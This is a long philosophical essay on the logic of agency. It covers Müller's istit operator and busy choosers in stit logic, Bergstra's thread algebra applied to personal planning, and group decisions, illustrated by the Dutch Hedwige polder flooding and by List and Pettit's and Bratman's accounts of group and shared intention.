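Belnap analyses a long run without adding a new operator. A runner keeps a steady pace and finishes a mile in ten minutes, though she could have dropped out at many points. No single choice guaranteed the finish, so Belnap treats the whole chain of choices up to the finishing line as the witness. This requires that there was no last moment at which she could have dropped out. If there had been one, say ten metres from the line, carrying on at that moment would have guaranteed the finish, and the definition would trace the whole run to that one choice. The analysis still applies only to runners who finish, so it does not cover someone who is running a mile and pulls a muscle halfway.

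Müller sets three requirements for an account of ongoing action. Someone who is doing something must have defaults for her future choices. Those choices must still be real when they come, so that she can depart from the defaults. And it must be possible that she was doing something she never finished.

### The istit operator

To meet these requirements, Müller adds the agent's current *strategy*, s, which assigns one of her choice cells to every moment. Adm(s, m) is the set of histories through m that remain possible if she follows s from m onwards. His new operator, *istit*, stands for "is seeing to it that". At moment m, with strategy s, an agent is seeing to it that φ if and only if

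1. φ is true at m on every history in Adm(s, m), and
2. φ is false at m on at least one history in H(m).

The second condition is unchanged. The first now covers what she would do later as well as the cell she chooses at present. She may still depart from the strategy, so it does not follow that φ is true.

Suppose Ruth is walking home. She passes a café at 5.10 and a friend's house at 5.20, and if she stops at either, she won't be home by six. Let k₁ be the history on which she stops at the café, k₂ the one on which she stops at her friend's, and k₃ the one on which she walks straight home. Her strategy is to walk on at both places. The last two columns show whether she sees to it, in each sense, that she will be home by six.

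| Time | Her cells | Deliberative operator, on k₃ | istit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.10, at the café | {k₁} and {k₂, k₃} | No | Yes |
| 5.15, between the two | {k₂, k₃} | No | Yes |
| 5.20, at her friend's house | {k₂} and {k₃} | Yes | Yes |
| 5.30, further on | {k₃} | No | No |

At 5.15 she has a vacuous choice, so she sees to nothing in the deliberative sense. Yet she is seeing to it that she will be home by six, because her strategy would take her there and k₂ is still possible. This remains true even if she later stops at her friend's, and people would say that she had been walking home when she changed her mind. A neighbour walking beside her who intends to visit the same friend makes the same movements at 5.15 but is not walking home.

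The strategy represents the agent's plans and intentions. Müller treats these as objective, and notes that they can play a role in court. His formal account does not require any particular origin for them, so Ruth's strategy could come from a mental decision at five o'clock or from years of taking the same route. Silvestre's *Logic, Planning Agency and Branching Time* also uses branching time to formalise agents who plan, a subject he thinks logicians of action had neglected.

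For simplicity, Müller defines strategies to cover every moment in the tree, including those the agent will never reach. This makes them much more complete than the partial plans Bratman describes. Nadia's plan to go to Paris did not cover a change of platform, but a strategy would have to.

The first condition is also very strict, because the strategy has to guarantee the result whatever else happens. An earthquake could stop Ruth from getting home, so in a complete model of the real world she may never count as walking home. Müller would leave such remote possibilities out of the model, but he postpones the details. Belnap and Perloff suggest a different remedy for their own operator, in which the agent guarantees that the result is highly probable. Applied to istit, this would let Ruth be seeing to it that she will very probably be home by six.

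Müller's operator still improves on an earlier account by the linguist David Dowty. Dowty's account depends on whether the house gets built in the "inertia" futures, where events take their expected course without interference. Critics objected that this is empty unless one can say what counts as interference. Müller's use of strategies at least makes clear which futures depend on the agent carrying on as she intends.

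The last row of the table shows another weakness. In the model, Ruth has no chance to turn aside after 5.20, so getting home is inevitable and she is no longer seeing to it, although she still has to walk there. A defender can add more places where she could stop, which would also be more realistic. But if she can stop at *any* moment, she has infinitely many choices before she reaches her door.

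### Busy choosers

A *busy chooser* is an agent who has infinitely many non-vacuous choices in a finite time. For example, her choices might come after half a minute, three quarters of a minute, seven eighths, and so on. Belnap's runner is a busy chooser because she has no last chance to drop out.

Müller excludes busy choosers to ensure that every strategy admits at least one history. If a strategy admitted no histories, every sentence would meet the first condition for istit, because there would be no admitted history on which it was false. Ruth could then be seeing to it both that she will be home by six and that she won't.

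Busy choosers also complicate reasoning about refraining. According to the Bochum notes, refraining from something can naturally be defined either as not seeing to it although one could, or as seeing to it that one does not see to it. For the deliberative operator, the two definitions are equivalent. At the office door, if Ruth leaves the umbrella behind, she refrains from seeing to it that she will get home dry, even on h₄, where she does get home dry.

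With the deliberative operator, refraining from refraining is the same as doing, as one would expect. If Ruth refrains from refraining, she could refrain but does not. Refraining requires the ability to see to the result, so she must have that ability. Anyone who is able to see to something and doesn't is refraining, so Ruth must be seeing to it. The argument in the other direction is just as short. Both arguments concern a single moment, so they also hold for busy choosers.

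Doing and refraining from refraining need not be equivalent under the achievement operator, which involves earlier moments. Belnap showed that without busy choosers, anyone who refrains from refraining from juggling sixteen balls does juggle them. He also drew a counterexample with a busy chooser, but admitted that he did not understand it intuitively. *Doing and refraining from refraining* (1994) proves that neither implies the other in any structure that contains a busy chooser.

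One can form infinitely many strings from "sees to it that" and "not", but many of them are equivalent. *Busy choice sequences refraining formulas and modalities* (1995) ranks models by how complicated their sequences of busy choices are. In models with complexity at most n, exactly 4n + 10 strings have different meanings.

Excluding busy choosers is convenient but hard to reconcile with the idea that people control their movements continuously. On Steward's account, a swimmer could stop at any moment during a stroke. If each such moment is a moment of choice in the stit sense, every swimmer is a busy chooser. Markkula and colleagues suggested that drivers adjust their steering only at intervals. Even if people controlled all their movements this way, the problem would remain, because choice cells represent what people could do rather than what they do, and a driver might be able to stop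 at any instant between two adjustments.

### Transitions in place of histories

Computer scientists often describe a system by its states and the transitions between them, and agency can be defined in the same terms. The definition groups the transitions from a state by how an agent acts in them. The agent brings it about that φ if φ is true of every transition in the group that contains the actual one, and false of some other transition from the same state. These are the two conditions of the deliberative operator, applied to transitions instead of histories. The approach suits programs, which can return to the same state many times, and it does not require agents to be independent.

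Suppose Ada and Ben are waiting in their cars at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. A coarse model might have three transitions, in which Ada crosses, Ben crosses, or both wait. Independence fails because there is no transition in which both cross. If Ada crosses, Ben has to wait, and by waiting he brings it about that he does not cross. Ada has therefore brought it about that *Ben* brings this about, which could not happen if independence held.

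A finer model could include attempts. Each driver can set off or not, and if both do, they meet in the middle and reverse. All four combinations are possible, so independence holds again. If Ada alone sets off, she still brings it about that Ben does not cross. But she no longer brings it about that Ben himself brings this about, because he could have set off too, and then his own choice would not have guaranteed that he stayed on his side. The two models can describe the same incident but differ on who made whom do what.

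Ongoing action raises a similar problem. If "Ada crosses" is one transition, the model has no state in which Ada is in the middle of crossing. A modeller can divide the crossing into ten transitions, but none of those has a middle either. Something else has to connect them, such as Müller's strategies or a thread that determines what comes next.

### Recent stit logics

Several recent papers simplify the treatment of time instead of extending it. The version in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) begins with the full tree of moments. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) calls the traditional operator "instantaneous", since it concerns what an agent can directly see to at a given moment, and so replaces the tree with a single moment divided into cells. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026)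 does the same to study whether people can have obligations they cannot fulfil. A single moment is enough for questions about what somebody ought to choose now, but it cannot describe Ruth at 5.15, whose only real choice is still to come.

Other recent work keeps time but divides it into steps. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds operators for successive moments, partly to formalise duties that persist over time. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers agents who act one after another. In one sense of responsibility, which it takes from the deliberative operator, an agent is responsible for a harm if her act removed the last possibility of avoiding it. Suppose five officials sign an order in turn and the third signature makes the harm unavoidable. Only the third official is responsible in this sense. Similarly, a runner's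 whole mile would be attributed to her choice at the last point where she could have dropped out.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) translates Markov decision processes into stit models. An action is optimal in the stit model exactly when it comes from an action that is optimal by Bellman's equation, and the same is true of strategies and policies. Such a translation can be no more informative about choice than the model it starts from. For example, if the modeller allowed several actions at each of the 24,000 steps of the modelled drive, the translation would produce 24,000 non-vacuous choices, even if the driver noticed few of them.

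## How can one agent's activity be modelled between its decisions?

Stit logic can express that Ruth is walking home at 5.15, but not what she will do at the next crossing if the light is red. Programmers need descriptions of that kind, because most of what a program does follows from instructions that somebody wrote earlier. Before he turned to decisions, Bergstra helped to develop *thread algebra* to provide such descriptions, and he later applied it to people. In this theory, a plan is a sequence of instructions, and a *thread* is the behaviour that results when an agent carries it out.

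### Waiting in a shop

Every basic action in the theory ends with a reply from the environment, which is either yes or no. If a is a basic action, such as looking at a clock, a plan can contain it in three forms. Bergstra and Middelburg (2018), in *A Short Introduction to Program Algebra with Instructions for Boolean Registers*, add two further instructions, for jumping and stopping:

| Instruction | What the agent does |
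|---|---|
| a | Performs a and goes on to the next instruction, whatever the reply |
| +a | Performs a, then goes on to the next instruction if the reply is yes and skips it if the reply is no |
| −a | The same, with yes and no exchanged |
| #k | Jumps to the kth instruction after this one |
| ! | Stops |

Take Bergstra's customer, who enters a shop where nobody serves him, and suppose that he will wait until 5.30 at the latest. His plan needs two tests. In *assistant* he looks to see whether an assistant is free, and in *clock* he looks to see whether it is 5.30 yet. The plan could be

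(−assistant ; #3 ; order ; ! ; −clock ; #3 ; leave ; !)^ω

where ω means that the list repeats without end. If an assistant is free, he skips the first jump, orders and stops. If not, the jump takes him to the clock. At 5.30 he skips the second jump, leaves and stops, and before 5.30 that jump takes him back to the beginning.

The thread leaves out the jumps and keeps only what he does. The expression x ⊴ a ⊵ y means "perform a, then continue as x if the reply is yes and as y if it is no". If the reply makes no difference, a ∘ x is enough, meaning "perform a, then continue as x". S stands for stopping. The customer's thread is then

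W = (order ∘ S) ⊴ assistant ⊵ ((leave ∘ S) ⊴ clock ⊵ W)

The W on the right sends him round again. Here are two runs of the same thread with different replies:

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | assistant: no | assistant: no |
| 2 | clock: no | clock: no |
| 3 | assistant: yes | assistant: no |
| 4 | order | clock: yes |
| 5 | stop | leave |
| 6 | | stop |

The runs diverge at step 3, although the customer selects nothing there. His plan allows exactly one action after each reply, and the replies come from the shop, so a branch in a thread is not a choice point. An outside observer may still not know what he will do. If she learns that the assistant will be busy when he first looks at the counter and free when he looks again, and that it is not yet 5.30, only the first run remains possible. Bergstra calls a thread without branches a *trace*, and describes how adding information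 about the replies turns possible behaviour into behaviour that has happened.

A customer who keeps asking himself whether to stay has a thread of the same form, even though he decides for himself each time. The test is called *ask myself*, and the reply is whatever he concludes. The notation shows where behaviour can branch, but one has to look at where the reply comes from to find out who or what chooses the branch.

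Programmers often call such tests decision points. Bergstra (2010), in *Steering Fragments of Instruction Sequences*, prefers "steering points". He argues that somebody has set the goals before steering begins, whereas decision making may include reflecting on them. He still allows that a single test is a "rudimentary form of decision making".

Stopping differs from *deadlock*, written D, in which the agent does nothing more but has not finished. A plan that contains only "order", with no instruction to stop, produces order ∘ D, so the customer would order and then stand there for ever. Endless waiting differs from both. If the plan had no clock test and no assistant ever came free, the customer would never finish, but he would keep looking.

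Different plans can produce the same thread. Bergstra and Middelburg give two repeating lists of instructions, one of four and one of five, that both amount to "repeat a until the reply is yes, then do b and stop". They also assign the same thread to an agent who endlessly repeats "a" and one who endlessly repeats "a, then a", because the two agree over any finite number of actions. Someone who knew what the customer would do after every possible reply still could not work out how many instructions his plan contains.

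### Taking turns by a fixed rule

A program may have to download a file while it responds to the keyboard. Computer scientists call this *multi-threading*, and on a single processor the threads have to take turns. Most theories of parallel processes assume *arbitrary interleaving*, so the model includes every order in which the steps could occur. In *Thread Algebra for Strategic Interleaving*, Bergstra and Middelburg object that languages such as Java do not work like this, because a definite rule determines which thread acts next. They call this *strategic interleaving*.

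The simplest rule is *cyclic interleaving*. The threads stand in a queue, the first performs one action, and what remains of it goes to the back. In symbols,

‖(⟨x ⊴ a ⊵ y⟩ ⌢ α) = ‖(α ⌢ ⟨x⟩) ⊴ a ⊵ ‖(α ⌢ ⟨y⟩)

Here ‖ applies the rule to a queue, α is the rest of the queue, and ⌢ joins two lists. Another equation removes a thread from the queue once it stops.

Bergstra and Middelburg (2007), in *A Thread Calculus with Molecular Dynamics*, work through a case with two short threads, which everyday actions make easier to follow. Suppose Mina, a teacher, is at home on Saturday. In thread P, she checks whether a parcel has come, and either unpacks it or phones the sender. In thread Q, she checks whether the washing machine has finished, and either hangs up the washing or folds towels:

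P = (unpack ∘ S) ⊴ parcel ⊵ (phone ∘ S)

Q = (hang ∘ S) ⊴ machine ⊵ (fold ∘ S)

If the parcel has come and the machine is still running, the rule gives this result:

| Turn | Queue before | Action | Reply | Queue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q | parcel | yes | Q, unpack ∘ S |
| 2 | Q, unpack ∘ S | machine | no | unpack ∘ S, fold ∘ S |
| 3 | unpack ∘ S, fold ∘ S | unpack | no effect | fold ∘ S, S |
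| 4 | fold ∘ S, S | fold | no effect | S, S |

Other replies would change what Mina does on turns 3 and 4, but not which thread's turn it is. With the same replies, arbitrary interleaving would allow six orders (PPQQ, PQPQ, PQQP, QPPQ, QPQP and QQPP), while the cyclic rule allows only PQPQ. For two threads of ten actions each, arbitrary interleaving would allow 184,756 orders, and the cyclic rule would still allow only one.

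Other rules give each thread several turns in a row, which reduces the number of switches, or let a thread continue until it yields control. *Process Algebra with Strategic Interleaving* (Bergstra and Middelburg, 2017) gives a general definition of such rules. Each rule is a function that takes the history of turns so far and a "control state", which holds any other relevant information, and returns the number of the thread that acts next. The control state might record which threads are waiting for a printer, for example. The history and control state together determine the next thread, so the agent doesn't select anything at a switch either.

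The rule can determine whether the work gets finished. Suppose one thread in a program reserves a file, then the printer, then prints and releases both, while another reserves the printer before the file. Under the cyclic rule, the first thread reserves the file and the second reserves the printer. Each then needs what the other has, so both are stuck. If each thread gets two turns in a row, the first reserves the file and the printer before the second can act. The second has to wait, but both eventually finish. A model with arbitrary interleaving includes both the order that gets stuck and those that finish, so it shows that the program *could* get stuck, but not whether it will under the rule that applies.

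### One person, several threads

Bergstra extended the idea to human beings in *Personal Multi-threading*. A thread here groups actions that share a purpose or some other logic, and almost anyone with a job and a private life has at least two. Threads can contain other threads. Mina's work might divide into teaching and running the school library, and her private life into family, housework and choir. Bergstra distinguishes multi-threading, in which only one thread is fully active at any moment, from multi-tasking, in which a person does two things at the same time, such as walking and talking.

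One of the threads may be an *executive thread*, which starts new threads, ends old ones and manages the switches. It is itself a thread, so something has to determine when its turn comes, even though it looks like the place where a person decides what to do next. If the executive thread always had to choose its own turns, a regress like Ryle's would begin. A fixed rule, such as an hour of planning every Sunday evening, would stop the regress. Bergstra prefers to leave out the executive thread and spread its work over all the threads.

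This creates what Bergstra calls the thread separation paradox. Suppose Mina is marking essays and wonders whether to turn to her tax return. She first needs to know whether she has the right papers, but checking them belongs to the tax thread, which is not active. Bergstra's solution is a lighter kind of activity, "contemplating", in which she considers the tax return without yet leaving the essays. He also describes a "pseudo-switch". If Mina answers an urgent message from her sister and goes straight back to marking, she has performed one action from the family thread without changing her frame of mind.

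How a full switch happens is less clear. In the formal theory a fixed rule determines it, but *Personal Multi-threading* attributes a person's switches mainly to choice, and sometimes to action determination. Applying the theory to people therefore reintroduces, at the switches, the choice that the mathematics had removed. The two accounts could be reconciled if people sometimes follow a rule and sometimes choose. The theory would then describe what Mina does within a thread better than how she moves between threads.

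Decisions can still cause switches indirectly. Mina may be unable to continue with the library until the head teacher approves a budget. His decision to sign it lets her resume without taking a decision herself. She might also resolve on Sunday to start her tax return on Wednesday at eight. If the resolution itself triggers the switch, it would count as one of Bergstra's "internalized" decisions, so his claim that a person hardly ever switches by decision holds mainly for decisions with an external outcome.

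All these threads are at least partly plans for the future, but people also find threads when they look back. Someone who has won a lottery three times may group the wins under "good luck", although none of them caused another and she never planned more than one ticket at a time. *Personal Multi-threading* calls this *multi-tracing*. Threads found this way can be useful. If Mina's earlier projects took ten years on average, she should probably not expect the next to take two. But such a thread is not evidence that she ever planned it, let alone that she once decided to start it. A biographer who looks for the moment when Mina "decided on a life in music" may be postulating a decision at the start of a thread that exists only in hindsight.

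### Where decisions enter: selling a house

A house sale combines long stretches of routine with a few acts that meet Bergstra's strict definition of a decision. In his study of selling, Bergstra distinguishes the owner's role from the broker's. The owner takes a *selling thread startup decision*, whose outcome includes information on prices and timing, such as the lowest price she would accept. The broker then carries out a sequence of instructions, which produces the selling thread. An owner who sells without a broker has both roles.

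The broker can do much of the work alone, such as advertising the house and showing people round. At certain points he has to ask the owner for a decision. In the terms of thread algebra, she is then a "service", a component that answers a request, and her answer settles how his thread continues. A very simple selling thread, in which the broker checks for bids once a day, might be

V = ((transfer ∘ S) ⊴ ask owner ⊵ V) ⊴ bid ⊵ V

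The broker checks for bids each day and asks the owner about any he finds. If she accepts, he transfers the house, and if she refuses, he goes back to checking. Suppose bids arrive on days 40 and 90, and she refuses the first and accepts the second, both in writing. The broker then takes 93 actions, since he checks 90 times, asks twice and transfers the house once. The owner takes three decisions: to start the thread, to reject the first bid and to accept the second. If she lets the first bid lapse by not answering, she takes only two.

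The example also shows how far Bergstra's vocabulary is from ordinary speech. An owner might say, "Last week I decided to sell my home, so I phoned a broker." Bergstra finds this problematic, because the owner cannot decide to sell until somebody has made a bid. At most, she decided last week to start a selling thread. The correction is useful when a sale falls through, since an owner may have started selling threads with three brokers without ever agreeing to sell to anyone.

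Her later decisions may need plans of their own. A bid may be valid only briefly, so she needs to prepare the checks for accepting one before any bid arrives. Even careful checks can go wrong because, as Bergstra points out, a quantity used twice within one condition may change between the two uses. For example, the owner might confirm that the buyer has a mortgage offer, spend two days on the other checks, and then check again and find that the offer has expired.

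An observer cannot tell from the thread what the opening decision was for. Bergstra imagines an owner who puts her house on the market at a very high price to make her neighbours' houses look cheap. Her broker could advertise, show people round and check for bids as he would in a real sale. Bergstra calls her decision only a "pseudo" startup decision because she does not expect to sell. Someone who followed every action of the broker could miss the difference, which lies in the owner's expectations and perhaps in the price.

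### How much the model explains

*Personal Multi-threading* describes dividing a person's life into threads as "suggestive", a way of looking at oneself that may help. The division is not descriptive, since it may be wrong, or prescriptive, since nobody is obliged to live that way. Bergstra calls the result a story from which a theory might one day develop.

One reason for caution is that different observers can divide the same life differently. Mina may count choir practice as a hobby, while her husband counts it as family time because their daughter sings too. Bergstra accepts that one can also put everything a person does into a single thread. The mathematics points the same way, since the interleaving of P and Q is itself a thread:

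((unpack ∘ hang ∘ S) ⊴ machine ⊵ (unpack ∘ fold ∘ S)) ⊴ parcel ⊵ ((phone ∘ hang ∘ S) ⊴ machine ⊵ (phone ∘ fold ∘ S))

Bergstra and Middelburg prove that finite threads under the cyclic rule can always be rewritten this way, so we can't tell from Mina's actions on Saturday whether she had two plans and a rule for alternating between them or one longer plan. Other evidence, such as two separate lists on the fridge, might tell us.

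Bergstra's test for success is also weak. He imagines a consultant who teaches a client to see herself as multi-threaded. If she is satisfied with this view and keeps it up, he says the theory has found an application, whether or not she gets more done. He leaves it to later research to find out how often this happens and whether it improves anyone's work.

Psychologists could test at least one of the paper's claims. Some people put off a task because they fear failing at it, and the fear may grow with the task's importance. Bergstra infers that such a person might start sooner if she came to see the task as less important. An experiment could compare people advised to see a task that way with people reminded how much is at stake. If the first group started sooner, the result would support his account of procrastination more than it would support thread algebra, because the argument does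 not depend on interleaving.

Threads are more useful for prediction when the instructions are written down. Bergstra uses "plan" for the owner's loose guide to her own decision making and "thread" for the broker's work, which the owner expects to be fairly predictable. If she had a copy of the broker's procedure, she could check whether he does what it requires after each reply. Even then, Bergstra acknowledges that people have more freedom in carrying out instructions than computers usually do.

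That freedom includes changing the plan, which *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats as what distinguishes an agent from a process. On its account, a process executes a program, while an agent pursues a goal by generating and revising courses of action with limited information, time and resources. By that standard, the customer in the shop behaves like a process while he follows his eight instructions. The paper also says an agent "continuously decides" what to do and how much effort to spend on deciding, which reintroduces the assumption that thread algebra avoids.

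The point about revision does not imply that agents decide continuously, since a broker may follow his procedure for weeks before he changes it. *Personal Multi-threading* allows that people extend and modify their plans, but acknowledges that this lies outside thread algebra. A thread can represent a change of course only if the new course was already one of its branches. Suppose that in the third week the broker thinks of advertising to people who are moving from abroad. If no instruction in his procedure mentioned them, the modeller has to write a new thread from that day on.

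## How do groups act when no one has decided?

The broker in a house sale can follow his own procedure for weeks without making a decision. But when a village, a company or a parliament acts, the activity may not carry out anyone's plan. Observers then often treat a vote or a statement from the management as the decision behind it. This is doubtful under Bergstra's definition of decision taking, which requires a decider who intends something and expects the outcome to help bring it about.

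### Votes without a common intention

Suppose 900 residents vote on whether to keep the village library open, and 470 vote yes. Some of the 470 want the books, some want to keep the building from a developer, and some expect the council to ignore the result and are voting in protest. We can't infer from the count what "the village" wants or expects. Bergstra doubts that large groups can have intentions or expectations, and infers that they seldom take decisions. But according to *Decision Taking as a Service*, a small board whose members discuss a matter openly and personally can have an intention as a group, even if their opinions differ.

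A vote can settle what a group does even when no one has decided. If a council's rules oblige it to follow a vote to keep a library open, the library stays open. This is social choice, a procedure that turns many individuals' preferences into one result, and Bergstra allows that a group may use it to determine an action. Walkers in dangerous country who vote on a route and then set off have settled where to go without taking a decision.

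In a representative democracy, votes and decisions alternate. Citizens elect people to office, the office-holders take decisions, and a smaller elected body ratifies them. A minister who signs a plan has taken a decision if she expects ratification, and she remains responsible for its consequences. Bergstra adds that in many political systems social choice, such as voting, is more powerful than decision taking.

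This argument depends on the members of a group having no common purpose, which is more likely in a large group but does not follow from its size. Bergstra names no number of members at which a group becomes too large. Five directors who vote the same way for incompatible reasons, without talking to each other, are in the same position as the 470 residents.

### Management without decisions

Organisations can also act without decisions when nobody votes. Bergstra describes "decision free management", in which leaders issue commands that do not result from any known process of deciding. Or they may make only vague declarations, such as mission statements, and leave staff to work out from informal rules what would please the leaders. Such organisations range from a strict chain of command to a loose collective whose members pursue the same abstract goal. He thinks this kind of management works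 well in fairly small organisations.

Management without decisions is less common than this suggests. *Decision Taking as a Service* counts a command as a decision only if it takes a tangible form, and otherwise as a mere speech act or gesture. By this definition, a manager who shouts instructions across a workshop may take no decisions all day, though she may take dozens if she sends the same instructions by email.

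Besides openness, protection against fraud and shared responsibility, Bergstra gives two reasons for installing a decision procedure anyway. One is that an organisation with a well-run procedure can respond faster to outside requests. He thinks recorded decisions are too slow for a driver at a red light, but a company with three weeks to answer an offer has time to write things down, and may lose the three weeks if nobody knows who is allowed to sign. The other reason is to avoid tunnel vision. A few people who manage in a continuous flow of activity may come to see only one way ahead, and a procedure can make them stop and look for others. He supports neither claim with data.

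A company that has operated without discrete decisions may also have to start making some for legal reasons. Dutch organisations above a certain size must have a works council, which represents the staff and deals with management in terms of proposed decisions.

### The Hedwige polder

Bergstra's main example of a group is the Dutch state. In 2005 the Netherlands and Flanders agreed by treaty to deepen the shipping channel in the Western Scheldt, the estuary through which ships reach the Belgian port of Antwerp. Deepening the channel damages tidal habitats, so they also agreed to create at least 600 hectares of tidal habitat in return. The plan included flooding the Hedwige polder, farmland beside the estuary in the Dutch province of Zeeland, on the Belgian border, that had been reclaimed from the sea in 1907. Many people in Zeeland opposed flooding it.

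The Dutch cabinet dropped the flooding in April 2009 and restored it in October. In 2010 a new coalition agreed to look for alternatives. By mid-2011 the government had decided to abandon the flooding, according to a motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on protected habitats, was not persuaded by the alternative, as Van Veldhoven (2012) complained that February in *Motie van het lid Van Veldhoven c.s.* In April the responsible junior minister, Henk Bleker, had a new plan to flood a third of the polder along with land elsewhere. He told parliament that the Commission would accept this as ecologically equivalent, according to the debate record, *Hedwigepolder* (Tweede Kamer, 2012).

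Parliament debated Bleker's plan again on 16 May, and the record, also titled the Tweede Kamer's *Hedwigepolder* (2012), shows opposition from several parties. Jacobi, of the Labour Party, asked the government to withdraw the plan, objecting to an extra cost of 190 million euros. Van Veldhoven, of the liberal party D66, called it less efficient than the old plan and twice as expensive. Van Gerven, of the Socialist Party, supported every motion to drop it because it did nothing about the repeated deepening of the estuary. Koppejan, a Christian Democrat, warned that rejecting the plan would bring full flooding back into consideration, and proposed a motion calling full flooding "unnecessary and undesirable". Parliament rejected the plan that month and left the matter until after the next elections.

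Bergstra denies that votes like these are decisions, because a vote can take place without any agent having the corresponding intentions and expectations. In the May debate, for example, some members wanted to drop the plan because the original one was cheaper, and the Socialists because they wanted no further deepening. A majority that combines such motives has settled that the plan will not go ahead, but we can't say what it wanted instead.

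He also mentions an earlier vote in the same parliament, under which the government was to start improving the waterway, prepare to flood the polder, look at the same time for ways to preserve it, and give those priority if they proved attractive enough. This resembles a program with branches more than an intention. Members who expected the polder to be flooded and members who expected it to be preserved could both vote for it.

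According to Bergstra, many of those involved wrongly assumed the polder could flood only after somebody had decided to flood it. In his view, something had to determine the action, but a series of votes could do that.

Bergstra's argument is weaker when applied to the cabinet, a small group whose members have clear roles and talk to each other. The cabinet's October 2009 resolution looks like a decision that did not last. Bergstra uses the term "decision shaking" for cases where people outside the decider's control destroy the authority of a decision already made. Some of what he calls a "cascade of so-called decisions" may have been real decisions that opponents shook.

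Bergstra favoured flooding the whole polder, partly from what he called a "green sentiment", and he disclosed that he owned farmland about seven kilometres away. His classification of the votes does not depend on this, and someone who wanted to keep the polder dry could accept it. He also believed that ministers free to act on their own intentions would probably have chosen full flooding by then, but that is a political judgement that his definition does not support.

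### How the polder came to flood

After the elections, the parties forming a government wrote in their coalition agreement that they had weighed all the alternatives and would flood the whole polder as soon as possible. That December, the new junior minister, Sharon Dijksma, set out the steps in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken*, 2012). Flanders had already begun the treaty's procedure for settling disputes, and the Commission had issued a formal warning. Dijksma expected the work to end in August 2019.

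It took three years longer. A royal decree, *Besluit van 14 november 2014* (Staatscourant, 2014), designated land for compulsory purchase. The Dutch Supreme Court made the expropriation final in 2018, according to a newsletter from Sigmaplan (2018), the Flemish flood-protection programme. Then concern about PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, interrupted the digging. The minister ordered eleven studies and measurements, which gave no reason to change the schedule, according to a letter from the Directoraat-generaal Natuur, Visserij en Landelijk gebied (2022), the ministry's department for nature. Work resumed after the minister's decision of 20 June 2022, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer (2022). Tidal water entered the site that October. Together with the Prosper polder on the Belgian side, the site now has 465 hectares of tidal habitat, according to OMReg,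 a database of such projects.

The acts that followed the 2012 elections fit the definition of decision taking much better than the votes that came before them. A few negotiators wrote the coalition agreement, and ministers with legal powers told others what to do next in documents, some of which Dutch law required. According to Dijksma's letter, the state could start formal expropriation only once it had adopted a land-use plan. Bergstra is right that a vote can settle a group's action, but the people who assumed that this particular action needed a decision were largely right too. That action falls under his exception for organisations that can do something only after a decision.

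### A committee that disagrees with its members

Philosophers who believe in group agents would question Bergstra's doubts about intentions. Christian List and Philip Pettit start from a puzzle about majority voting, the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose a committee of three has to advise on whether the state should flood a polder. All three members accept that it should if and only if two premises are true: the treaty requires new tidal nature, and there is no adequate alternative site.

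| | Does the treaty require it? | Is there no alternative? | Flood the polder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aukje | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bas | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lawyers already knew this problem from courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it also affects procedures other than majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from the members, give every member equal weight and treat every proposition in the same way. If the agenda includes two premises and their conjunction, no such procedure always gives a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

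The committee therefore has to choose what to vote on. If it votes only on the conclusion, it will advise against flooding but have no agreed reason to give the minister. If it votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows from them, it will recommend flooding although two of its three members are against it. With three premises, the committee could even endorse a conclusion that all its members reject. This happens if each member rejects a different premise, because every premise then passes by two votes to one.

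In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue from such cases that a group can have attitudes distinct from those of its members. They don't believe in a group mind that exists independently of the members. The committee's judgements depend entirely on what its members think and do, but not issue by issue, so we could know what each member thinks about flooding without knowing what the committee thinks. To predict its advice, we have to know what it has accepted before and how it handles conflicts. On their view, a group is an agent if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on these in a reasonably consistent way.

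When a committee has to answer letters, defend its advice in court and apply the same reading of the treaty to the next polder, its members have to reason from the committee's judgements and set aside their own. This makes it less convincing to say, as a sceptic might, that "the committee believes the treaty requires it" is only shorthand for a voting rule and its result, though that claim is hard to refute for a single meeting.

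This weakens Bergstra's argument, since voting on premises works as well with 900 people as with three. If an electorate consistently voted this way, its size would not prevent it from having intentions. But List and Pettit's test is demanding, and the Dutch parliament probably failed it over the polder. If parliament were split into three equal blocs, one for full flooding, one for partial flooding and one for none, two thirds of the members would oppose each option, and a parliament that voted on one option at a time would reject all three.

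### What it takes to intend something together

List and Pettit's groups have procedures. Two people who paint a house together usually have none, and yet they are doing more than painting side by side. Michael Bratman, whose planning theory explains how one person's intentions guide later acts, extended it to such cases in *Shared Intention* (1993). On his account, you and I intend to paint the house together if

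1. each of us intends that *we* paint it,
2. each of us intends that we do so because of both these intentions, and through plans that fit together, and
3. all this is common knowledge between us.

The plans don't have to be complete or identical. If I want the whole house red and you want it blue, and neither of us will give way, our plans don't fit. If neither of us minds what colour it is, we can start scraping off the old paint and choose a colour later. The shared intention may have grown out of a conversation over the fence, without anyone ever making a decision.

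Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves out what binds the painters to each other. In *Walking Together* (1990), she considers two people out for a walk. If one draws ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, but would not be if they merely happened to be walking the same way. Gilbert explains this entitlement with the idea of a *joint commitment*. Each person openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and afterwards neither can cancel the commitment alone.

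The two accounts differ on a case in which two hikers agree to climb to the top of a hill, but halfway up each privately gives up the idea and says nothing. Gilbert holds that they still share the intention because neither has released the other, while on Bratman's account they no longer share it. Bratman replies that obligations usually accompany shared intentions but don't constitute them. Two singers can intend to sing a duet together even if they understand that either may stop at any time.

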